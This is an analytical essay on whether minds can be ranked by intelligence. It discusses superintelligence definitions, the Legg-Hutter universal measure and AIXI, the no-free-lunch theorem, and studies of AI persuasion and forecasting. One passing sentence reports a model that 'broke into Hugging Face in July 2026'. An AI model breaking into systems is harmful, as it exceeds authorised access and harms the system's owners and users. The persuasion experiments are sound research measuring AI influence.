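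Minds therefore form a partial order, a ranking in which only some pairs can be compared. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that nobody can list all minds from least to most intelligent without making arbitrary choices. But as long as doing better at each task raises a mind's score, their Model Y ranks C above humans, whether the scores are 3 and 3.5 or 40 and 90.

Felten made the same reply to Kelly with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, and there may be no correct way to weigh these against one another. Yet every major-league centre fielder is far better at the job than Felten, because each is better than him at every part of it.

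Comparisons can also be reliable without dominance. Humans beat B at the fourth task, so B does not dominate them, but B's average is higher unless that task counts for at least half of the total. Someone who thinks no single task matters that much can say that B is more intelligent without choosing exact weights. Bostrom makes this kind of claim in his 2014 book when he places the best AI of the time far below humans "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the sentence as an example of ranking minds along a line, but the claim requires only that the reasonable metrics agree. They rely on the same kind of agreement when they grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

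In his essay, Kelly himself makes a prediction that depends on comparing minds. He writes that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this with physical work, where machines as a class beat humans at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything, even after two hundred years of industry. His prediction may well be true, but it can be true only if it also makes sense to say that one machine could do everything better than humans.

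Kelly bases his forecast on the claim that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. This is a good reason to expect specialized machines to beat general ones, but a weaker reason to think that general machines cannot beat humans, whom he also regards as a compromise shaped by evolution. Trade-offs apply most strictly when resources are fixed. Humans in the table have 24 points, and a system with the same total could beat them on one task only by doing worse on another. C has 28 points, so it could beat them on one task without doing worse on any other.

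### What the definitions require

Good's definition requires a machine to outperform the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation, so dominating the average person is not enough. If the best human at each of the four tasks scores 9, neither B nor C comes close to qualifying.

The machine also has to be *far* better, and dominance shows only that it is better, not by how much. Measuring the gap doesn't require a single scale, because each task can have its own margin. A machine might prove in an hour what takes the best mathematician a year, and win ninety-nine negotiations out of a hundred against the best negotiator. Nobody has to say which of these leads is larger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested a rougher standard in his blog post *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* By that standard, a superintelligence would be to von Neumann,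 in understanding and insight, what von Neumann was to an average person.

Some forecasts do need a common scale. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes Altman's claim that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On that formula, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, which makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts. Dominance doesn't establish that. If the scores for the four tasks were squared, C would still dominate humans, but the sizes of the gaps would all change. Good's definition doesn't need a unit, but anyone who says that intelligence itself will grow exponentially has to supply one.

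Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest" allows the machine some weaknesses, so it requires slightly less than dominance. But whether a machine meets this standard depends on how the domains are counted. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, illustrates the definition with a diagram of twenty domains, in which a superintelligence beats humans at seventeen and a "savant" beats them at only two. If a critic split each of the superintelligence's three weak domains into ten smaller ones, the same machine would lose at thirty domains out of forty-seven.

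Splitting activities into smaller ones can also cause trouble for Good's definition. A machine that plays better chess than anyone might still handle one rare endgame worse than a specialist. If activities are split finely enough, the best human will probably do at least one of them better than the machine. Good must have meant activities of a reasonable size, such as chess or designing machines, and read that way, his definition is vague in the way everyday terms are.

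People also disagree about which humans AI should be compared with. The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (February 2026) objects that tests compare AI with individuals, although human intelligence works mainly through groups, shared language and institutions. This is a fair objection to treating exam results as evidence of superintelligence. A forecaster can answer it by comparing AI with groups instead. According to Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, fourteen researchers at Google DeepMind have done so, defining superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans.

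### When the list of tasks is open

The example had four tasks, but real life has no agreed list of tasks. A reader commenting on Felten's post wrote that coaches know the component skills of playing centre field and can measure them, but doubted that anyone understands the components of intelligence as well.

Dominance is harder to establish when the list of tasks is open, but the claim is still meaningful. Each task at which a machine beat the best humans would add to the evidence that it dominated them, and one task at which it lost would refute the claim. Most general claims are in the same position. For example, biologists say that mammals have hearts, although they have not examined every mammal.

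If the list of tasks has no restrictions, no machine could succeed at all of them. Suppose the task is to name a number other than the one that machine M names when given the same instruction. M fails whatever it names, and a child who picks a different number succeeds. A task like this can be defined for any person too. Requiring success at every definable task would therefore make superintelligence impossible, but only because the requirement is absurd. Bostrom's restriction to domains "of interest" excludes such tasks.

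Tasks that depend on being human are harder to sort. In his exchange with Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked whether outdoing people at "everything" would include human goals such as achieving notoriety, vindicating pet ideas or promoting Christian ideals. Some of these could be tests of skill. Others might be like the under-twelves' chess championship, which the world champion cannot win because he is too old. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about other species. It would be unfair for a dolphin to think people stupid because they cannot talk to it by echolocation.

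One way to separate skill from identity is to hide who did the work. Suppose a letter of condolence comforts a widow until she learns that a machine wrote it. The machine had the skill to write the letter, but it could not give her the sympathy of someone who has also lost a husband. If the letter fails even when she believes a friend wrote it, the machine lacks the skill. This test would not settle every case, since a therapist's work may depend on both skill and identity. But it lets a forecaster say which tasks are on the list and why, so others can dispute the choices.

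### Whether abilities rise together

The choice of weights matters much less when abilities tend to rise and fall together, as they largely do in humans. People who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a statistical quantity called *g*, for general intelligence. If scores on a hundred tests all rise with *g*, a person with a much higher *g* will probably do better on most of them.

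Pinker accepts that *g* is a real and useful measure, but in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* he calls the idea of general intelligence in AI meaningless. The writer Sarah Constantin thought these views were inconsistent. She suggested that if *g* measures something about minds in the abstract, it should still make sense well beyond the highest level seen in humans, though not to infinity. Aaronson passed her question on to Pinker and published his answer.

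Pinker replied that *g* describes differences within the narrow range of human intelligence. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a more powerful engine will often have a better sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could use it to design a "supervehicle". As a counterexample, he pointed to programs of the 1970s, which could already recall strings of digits far better than any person and beat people at several other parts of an IQ test, yet could do almost nothing else.

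The old programs are his best evidence. In people, an excellent memory for digits is a sign of other abilities, but in those programs it was not. We therefore can't safely extend *g* from people to machines unless someone shows that the correlations still hold. His point that *g* is not a mechanism matters less. Pinker himself says horsepower is a meaningful variable even though it doesn't explain how cars move, and engineers can use it to compare a new engine with every earlier one.

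For AI, the relevant correlations are those among AI systems, and the evidence is mixed. The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than fifty benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single index of capability. Such an index would be of little use if models' scores on different benchmarks were unrelated. But Pinker notes that statisticians can extract one main component from *any* set of correlated scores, so an index does not prove that one underlying ability produces the scores. Models may improve on many benchmarks together because developers use more computing power and train them for all of those benchmarks.

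Some results do not follow the pattern. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues tested leading models on tasks including abstraction and predicting short sequences. Some newer models did worse than older ones, according to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), although recent models had been solving mathematical problems that had stayed open for decades. A correlation can hold despite exceptions like this. It would be more doubtful if models kept improving on the tests that companies care about but not on the others.

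In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers found a way to argue for an explosion without using the word "intelligence". He starts with any one capacity that helps its owner build systems with more of it, such as skill at designing AI. If other capacities that people care about increase along with it, a rise in that one skill is enough to make the argument interesting. Chalmers needs no total score or complete list of abilities, but he does need the correlation to continue above the human level. Skill at designing AI might bring skill at physics and do nothing for diplomacy, and the machines would then become superhuman at physics but not at diplomacy. Experiments could show which capacities rise together, so this version of the argument makes the dispute one about evidence rather than meaning.

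### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns against building superintelligence. Its online supplement includes *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, which answers "No" and accepts that AI could meet bottlenecks and plateaus. But it points out that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between machines and humans.

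The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is an effective answer to the charge that general comparisons of intelligence are meaningless, because nearly everyone accepts it. It is also a better model for superintelligence than strict dominance, which means being better at everything. Humans do not beat chimpanzees at everything, since a chimpanzee in a forest probably judges branches and finds fruit better than most people would. Humans are still more intelligent overall, because one would have to give enormous weight to a few such skills to conclude otherwise. People can also do many things, such as going to the Moon, that chimpanzees cannot do at all.

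The comparison shows that the idea of a large gap between minds makes sense, and that one such gap exists. It is much weaker evidence that another gap is possible above humans. The supplement supports that claim with the book's further argument that biological brains have limitations machines lack.

Pinker's objection is of this second kind. He calls superintelligence "incoherent", yet he told Aaronson that people could define it and would recognize it if they saw it. He compares it to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine although no actual physiology produces them. Aaronson replied that whatever people could recognize is coherent, whether or not it can exist. By that standard, Pinker is forecasting that nobody will ever build a superintelligence. His reasons are that single tasks such as driving have proved very hard to automate and that companies have little incentive to duplicate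 a whole human.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In late 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized. He gave the example of chess, where he said computers easily beat people because a brain does not have enough memory to search through the possible moves. He said people's sense that their own intelligence is general is an illusion.

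Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. In his view, the brain is general because it is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

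LeCun and three other researchers responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that what a brain could do with unlimited resources is irrelevant, because people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny part of all possible problems, and they don't notice the rest. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that beats him.

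Hassabis and LeCun can both be right about chess. Hassabis calls people general in the sense that a patient person with pencil and paper can carry out every step of a chess program. But if the program examines a million positions a second and the person needs a minute for each, one second of the program's search would take the person nearly two years without sleep. LeCun is talking about what people can do in the time available, which is usually the more useful sense for a forecast about machines in the real world.

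The Decoder described Hassabis as accusing LeCun of a category error, but the accusation is really that LeCun mixed up two meanings of a word. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither kind of generality. LeCun has also put his view more mildly. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called the name AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". Even if the name is badly chosen, the thing it refers to could still be possible.

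LeCun does expect machines to eventually surpass humans "in all domains where humans are intelligent", according to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. As one commenter there observed, most people would call that AGI. The goal that he and his co-authors propose, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also fill gaps where humans have no skill. Such a system would dominate humans on a restricted list of tasks, and the word "important" restricts that list as "of interest" does in Bostrom's definition.

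Their proposal differs from Bostrom's definition in judging a machine by how quickly it learns new tasks rather than by how many it can already do. They say this gives a clear measure of progress. Learning speed does suit an open list of tasks better, because a judge can invent a task the machine has never seen. But if one machine learns languages faster and another learns surgery faster, their learning speeds form only a partial order, as their scores did.

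### Uneven abilities in 2026

Current AI systems look more like B than C. Early in 2026, Liam Price, an amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a number theory problem that had been open for about sixty years. According to Nautilus, the model supplied the main idea and leading mathematicians checked the proof. Riemer and Peter agree that AI models will beat nearly everyone at drafting a contract or writing code, but say the models remain hopeless at some things any child can do.

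Several experts name learning from experience as a weakness of current AI. Riemer and Peter write that the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was "identical afterwards to what it had been before", because a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. In The Week, Bostrom compares working with current AI to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit who is always on their first day in the job. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* quotes him praising their coding and mathematics, but he also thinks they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

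Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against drawing large conclusions from single cases. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no human would make, but people fall for optical illusions that might look just as ridiculous to another kind of mind. Likewise, a high IQ score is poor evidence that a machine has broad abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines' abilities to remain uneven, and they think a machine with remarkable strengths and some lasting weaknesses is much more likely than one that beats people at almost everything.

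Riemer and Peter have a point about the machines of 2026 when they say that the question of whether humans or machines are more intelligent "does not compute". The answer depends on how much learning from experience matters compared with mathematics, and sensible people can disagree about that. But they go too far in treating this as permanent, because a later system could have B's strengths without its weakness.

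Felten expected machines to pass humans gradually, in one dimension after another, with no single moment at which they became more intelligent. Any date for superintelligence would then depend heavily on the ability that improves most slowly. If B's first three scores rose to a perfect 10 while its fourth stayed at 3, it might transform mathematics and engineering decades before it met Good's definition, or without ever meeting it.

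## Is there a universal measure of intelligence, and does it have a maximum?

Systems like B and C are hard to rank because there seems to be no neutral way to decide how much each task should count. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who later worked at Google DeepMind, proposed one. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition they condensed from experts' informal ones. They then turned it into a formula that scores anything that acts, from a fly to a supercomputer. If the formula is right, "more intelligent than humans" has an exact meaning. The formula also gives intelligence a maximum, which at first sight rules out an intelligence explosion.

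### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The letter π stands for the agent, anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. The letter μ stands for an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward, sometimes at random. The sum, Σ, runs over every computable environment, meaning every one whose probabilities a program could calculate. Legg and Hutter know of no evidence that the physical world falls outside this set.

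*V*(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so *V* lies between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If there is one round and a correct guess earns 1, an agent that guesses "one" has a *V* of 0.5, because exactly one head comes up half the time, and an agent that guesses "two" has a *V* of 0.25.

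Expected reward differs from success in a single case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note each time, until the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes". A player too dim to notice the pattern might say "no" and live, but this luck would add little to his average reward over many environments.

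*K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string almost never has a description much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−*K*) halves with every extra bit, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

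Legg and Hutter chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula 2*k*^4 − 20*k*^3 + 70*k*^2 − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward people for preferring simple patterns. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards agents for the same preference by giving simple environments more weight.

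*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight. The justification is questionable, because preferring the simplest explanation of one environment is different from treating simple environments as more important. By most people's standards, running a hospital takes more intelligence than continuing a repeating pattern of letters, but a hospital takes a far longer program to describe and so gets almost no weight in Legg and Hutter's measure. Legg and Hutter could answer that anyone who can run a hospital would also do well in many simple environments. That is probably true of people, but it need not be true of a program built to run hospitals.

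### Every agent gets a number

The formula gives every agent one score, so any two agents can be compared. An agent that acts at random scores low. A simple learner, which keeps a table of the actions that have led to reward, scores higher because nearly every environment has some regularity it can exploit. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores below the simple learner because it can only play chess.

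Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score on this scale. They thought people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the senses. If so, a machine could surpass the human score without doing anything that people would find impressive.

No agent dominates another over all computable environments, as Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), so we cannot drop the weights and rely on dominance as we can with system C. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards only what the apparently worse one does, much as in the number-naming task that machine M could not win. Any ranking therefore depends on how much weight such environments get.

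Nobody can calculate the weights exactly, because no general method can prove that a program for an environment is the shortest one. Legg and Hutter compare this to randomness, which also has an exact definition that nobody can fully test. They suggest generating random environments, trying the agent in each and weighting the results by the length of the program used. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses how to turn the definition into a practical test. An older, related test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, uses a kind of complexity that computers can calculate, and people have taken it. One of its easier questions asks for the next letter after a, d, g, j (the answer is m). But the C-Test only asks people to spot patterns, and Legg and Hutter think a proper test should make them act and deal with the consequences.

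### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. On a computer with a built-in command for chess, a chess program could be a few bits long. Legg and Hutter therefore have to name a reference machine, an idealized computer on which to measure every program. Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game and chess. If one had a 2-bit program and the other a 5-bit program, their weights would be 0.25 and about 0.031.

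| | Reward at guessing | Reward at chess | Score if guessing has the short program | Score if chess has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.203 | 0.050 |
| Deep Blue | 0.1 | 1 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

The simple learner is more intelligent on one machine and Deep Blue on the other, although neither has changed.

The choice of machine can greatly affect the universal measure, though it hardly matters for many purposes. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it first runs a translation program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of that program. Because the universal measure has complexity in the exponent, a 100-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

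Leike and Hutter used this freedom to build a very bad set of weights. They gave a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed routine, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The routine can be anything a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left button. An agent that plans with these weights might be 99 per cent confident that it is in this environment. Since rewards can't exceed 1, its expected reward for pressing another button is then at most 0.01, and it will keep pressing the left one as long as it expects more reward than that from doing so. If it is actually in an ordinary environment, it never finds out, because the two look identical until it departs from the routine.

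On a machine with weights like these, the routine scores close to the maximum. AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on the original machine, can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank, though they expected little difference between simple machines when the agents were highly intelligent. One remedy would be to allow only simple reference machines. But measuring a machine's simplicity requires another machine, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this only replaces one choice of machine with another.

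The universal measure therefore does little to solve the problem of weights. There may be no correct reference machine, but many are unreasonable, such as any with chess or a threat of eternal punishment built in. As with Bostrom's reasonable metrics, we could fairly call one agent more intelligent than another if it scored higher on every machine that sensible people would accept. The need to choose a machine doesn't make the score a category error, because every agent has exactly one score once someone has chosen.

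### Why the measure has a ceiling

On Legg and Hutter's reference machine, no program is the beginning of a longer program, so the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. The formula multiplies each weight by a reward of at most 1 and adds the results, so no agent can score more than 1.

No agent can reach 1 either. Suppose one environment rewards the agent only if its first move is left, another rewards it only if that move is right, and the two look identical beforehand. Whichever move the agent makes, it fails in one of them. More thinking would not prevent this, because the agent has no way to know which environment it is in before it moves.

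AIXI gets the highest possible score. It weights every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it predicted what AIXI has seen so far. It then searches all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The measure scores agents by expected reward under the same starting weights, so no agent can beat AIXI. This is unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from Hutter's earlier theory of AIXI. Nobody can build AIXI, since it would have to calculate Kolmogorov complexity and then search an impossible number of futures.

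AIXI is also not the best agent for every job, because it starts out knowing nothing about Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car it drove. Google's driving software would drive more safely, though it would perform worse in almost every other environment.

Many definitions of intelligence imply a maximum. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, defines the most basic kind as choosing the best actions given one's sensations, memories and goals, and treats real minds as approximations to that ideal. This definition sets a maximum because no choice can be better than the best one. But it leaves open how far people fall short of the ideal, which is what matters for superintelligence.

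### Tic-tac-toe and chess

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, used tic-tac-toe to illustrate how intelligence could have a maximum. In a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, nobody can behave more intelligently than a child who has mastered perfect play, which is easy to learn and never loses. A computer a million times faster could play more games, but it would not play better.

Perfect play also exists in chess. In principle, a computer could follow every line of play to its end and mark each final position as a win, loss or draw. It could then work backwards, assuming each player picks their best move, until it had found the right move in every position. This is far too much calculation for any real computer. Hutter thought there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect player for chess, but probably not for Go. Real programs can keep getting closer to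 perfect chess without reaching it.

Intelligence has a maximum in both tic-tac-toe and chess. People already reach it in tic-tac-toe, but chess programs have surpassed every human. Like progress that levels off, a ceiling threatens Good's argument only if it is close to the human level.

Hutter considered whether people might already be near the top of the universal scale, almost as good at achieving their goals as anything could be, since behaviour that looks irrational often makes sense once an observer understands the person's goals. He doubted it but said he could not rule it out. Dogs are more intelligent than worms and people are more intelligent than dogs, and he saw no good reason for the series to stop near us. This extrapolates from a few cases, though the opposite view would require evolution to have stopped, by coincidence, just short of the maximum.

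### Whether an explosion depends on the scale

Suppose perfect chess counts as an intelligence of 1, and a program's intelligence, *I*, rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. There is no explosion on this scale. Hutter then measures the same program by 1/(1 − *I*), which grows without bound as *I* approaches 1.

| *I* | 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

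On the new scale, the program's intelligence goes to infinity before the end of the year. Both scales put all programs in the same order, so we can't use a ranking to decide which scale is right. Whether there is a finite-time singularity in intelligence therefore depends on which scale we choose.

Hutter found the original scale more plausible, since an extra 0.001 seems to make a program only a tiny bit more intelligent, whatever its starting score. That intuition is not always reliable. If a project has a thousand steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete about one project in 23,000. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete more than one in three. Here 1/(1 − *I*) is the natural scale, because it gives the average number of steps per mistake, which rises from 100 to 1,000.

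But if the thousand steps were separate exam questions, the same improvement would only raise the expected mark from 990 to 999, which the original scale describes better. Real-world effects can therefore determine a scale for intelligence, but someone has to choose which effect to use, and different scales suit different effects.

Hutter also raised the possibility that in a society of agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survived or held power, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race. A small increase in intelligence would then have enormous consequences. Conversely, a large increase in machine intelligence could have little effect in a field where luck decides nearly everything.

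A suitable scale can turn almost any steady rise in intelligence into an exponential one, so a prediction of exponential growth depends on the scale chosen. Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion could avoid this problem by predicting an effect instead, such as "The time needed to design a new chip will fall from two years to two days," which means the same thing on every scale of intelligence.

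### No free lunch

Some critics think no mind could be better than others at every kind of problem, and they cite a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two methods of searching for solutions do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. A method that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

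For example, suppose the task is to see the first three digits of a four-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the fourth. There are sixteen possible sequences. Each three-digit beginning can be followed by either 0 or 1, so any rule is right for exactly eight of the sixteen. Predicting that the third digit will repeat works no better than predicting that it will change, and even a very intelligent predictor would do no better across all sixteen sequences than someone tossing a coin.

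Critics have extended this into a general principle about evolution and engineering. They argue that adapting a mind to some problems makes it worse at others, just as a body that suits one way of life is a handicap in another. No animal, for example, swims like a tuna, flies like a swift and digs like a mole. On this view, a superintelligence is easy to define but impossible to build, like an animal fitter than every species in that species' own habitat.

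The theorem cannot support this conclusion, because the actual world is not an even mixture of all possible problems. If sequences like 0000 and 1111 come up more often than the others, then "expect the last digit again" is right more than half the time. Legg and Hutter answered a version of this objection from the philosopher Bruce Edmonds by pointing out that their measure does not weight environments equally. The reply does not depend on their particular weights. Things usually fall when people drop them, and food that nourished someone yesterday usually nourishes her today. Minds that expect such regularities do better in the actual world, and they do worse only in worlds where the regularities fail, where nobody has to live.

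If the theorem ruled out a general advantage for machines over people, it would also rule out the one people have over lizards.

As a claim about engineering, the extended principle resembles Kelly's point about trade-offs and can be answered the same way, since humans are a compromise too. A general program can also call on a chess program when it needs to play chess, whereas an animal has only one body.

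### Forecasting

People might still be near the ceiling in particular tasks. This could be because the task is easy, like tic-tac-toe, or because chance decides most of the result, as in the game with two coins, where no mind can guess right more than half the time.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think chance makes this true of some very important tasks. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and argues that there are few real tasks in which machines will far outperform people, as they did in chess. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against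 their own self-interest".

Squared-error scores show how people could be close to the limit in forecasting. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 per cent will average 0.21, where 0 is perfect, because the event sometimes doesn't happen. A forecaster who says 60 per cent will average 0.22, so even a mind that knew the exact chance would beat her by only 0.01.

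But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Seventy per cent may be the best estimate from published polls, while someone who had also read every local newspaper might rightly say 90 per cent, and her average score would be 0.09. A machine can read more than any team of people. Whether the extra reading contains much useful information about elections is uncertain, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction in effect assumes that it doesn't.

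A tournament could test the bet by giving AI systems and teams of trained forecasters the same questions before the events happen. If every event had a 70 per cent chance and the two sides always said 70 and 60 per cent, it would take more than 300 independent questions for the gap between their scores to reach twice its standard error. The organizers would also have to decide what "meaningfully" means. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions are imprecise. People have known minor faults, such as giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, and it is unclear how much to allow for them.

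### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion in four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI system that tried to change their minds, and then rated the policy again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

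The human persuaders included the top tenth of an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them, then tried again.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
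|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

A lead of four or five points may look small partly because of the scale. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

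AI seems to have won because it could write more in the time available. Its average reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across both humans and machines, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did.

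Human slowness mattered here, although Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that it is irrelevant to most tasks. The coached debaters were not close to the ceiling for persuading someone by text. They might have done better if they could have pasted in prepared facts during the conversation, but their coaching tool was only for practice. The gap might also be smaller in speech, because nobody can take in 294 spoken words in a second.

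However, people can change their opinion about a policy without acting, let alone acting against their own interest. The fourth experiment came closer to testing whether AI can persuade people to do that. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some talked to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more, and those who talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

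This striking result counts against the reason behind the prediction, which was that people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be. It does not refute the prediction itself, which concerns persuading people to act against their self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity of their own accord. By that standard, donations with only £1 at stake do not test the prediction. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, counts the predictions on forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will, but the donations do not show this for persuasion against self-interest.

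Most of the effect on opinions also faded. Five to ten months later, the shift from talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift from talking to humans had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. The lasting effect of one conversation may have a low maximum, though a machine could have more conversations.

A proper test of the prediction would involve people doing something costly that they would refuse on reflection, such as sending their savings to a stranger. No ethics committee would approve it. Fraud investigators could come closer by comparing how much money AI systems and experienced human swindlers take from similar victims after the same amount of contact.

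## Does greater intelligence make a mind less predictable or more?

Vinge's prediction horizon avoids most of the trouble over measuring intelligence. It requires no scale, only machines that outthink people at whatever decides the course of events. Vinge did not set out his reasoning in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. Nobody can predict what a mind will do without being at least as intelligent as that mind.
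2. People will not be as intelligent as a superintelligence.
3. Superintelligences will drive events.
4. Therefore people will not be able to predict events.

In a series of posts in 2008, Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect that greater intelligence makes a mind easier to predict for anyone who knows its goal. An agent that pursues a goal well rules out nearly every result except the few that serve it, and the more capable the agent is, the fewer results are left.

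### Moves and wins

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, gives the usual argument that only an equal can predict a mind. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Since hardly anyone plays that well, few people can predict its moves.

This argument is sound, but it rules out less than it seems to. A spectator who can guess 95 per cent of a grandmaster's moves will miss two on average in a 40-move game, and those two may be the ones that win it. She could therefore predict nearly every move of a player who would easily beat her. The argument also does not apply to choices that take no special skill. For example, a father may know what his daughter will order for dinner even if she is a barrister who wins every debate with him.

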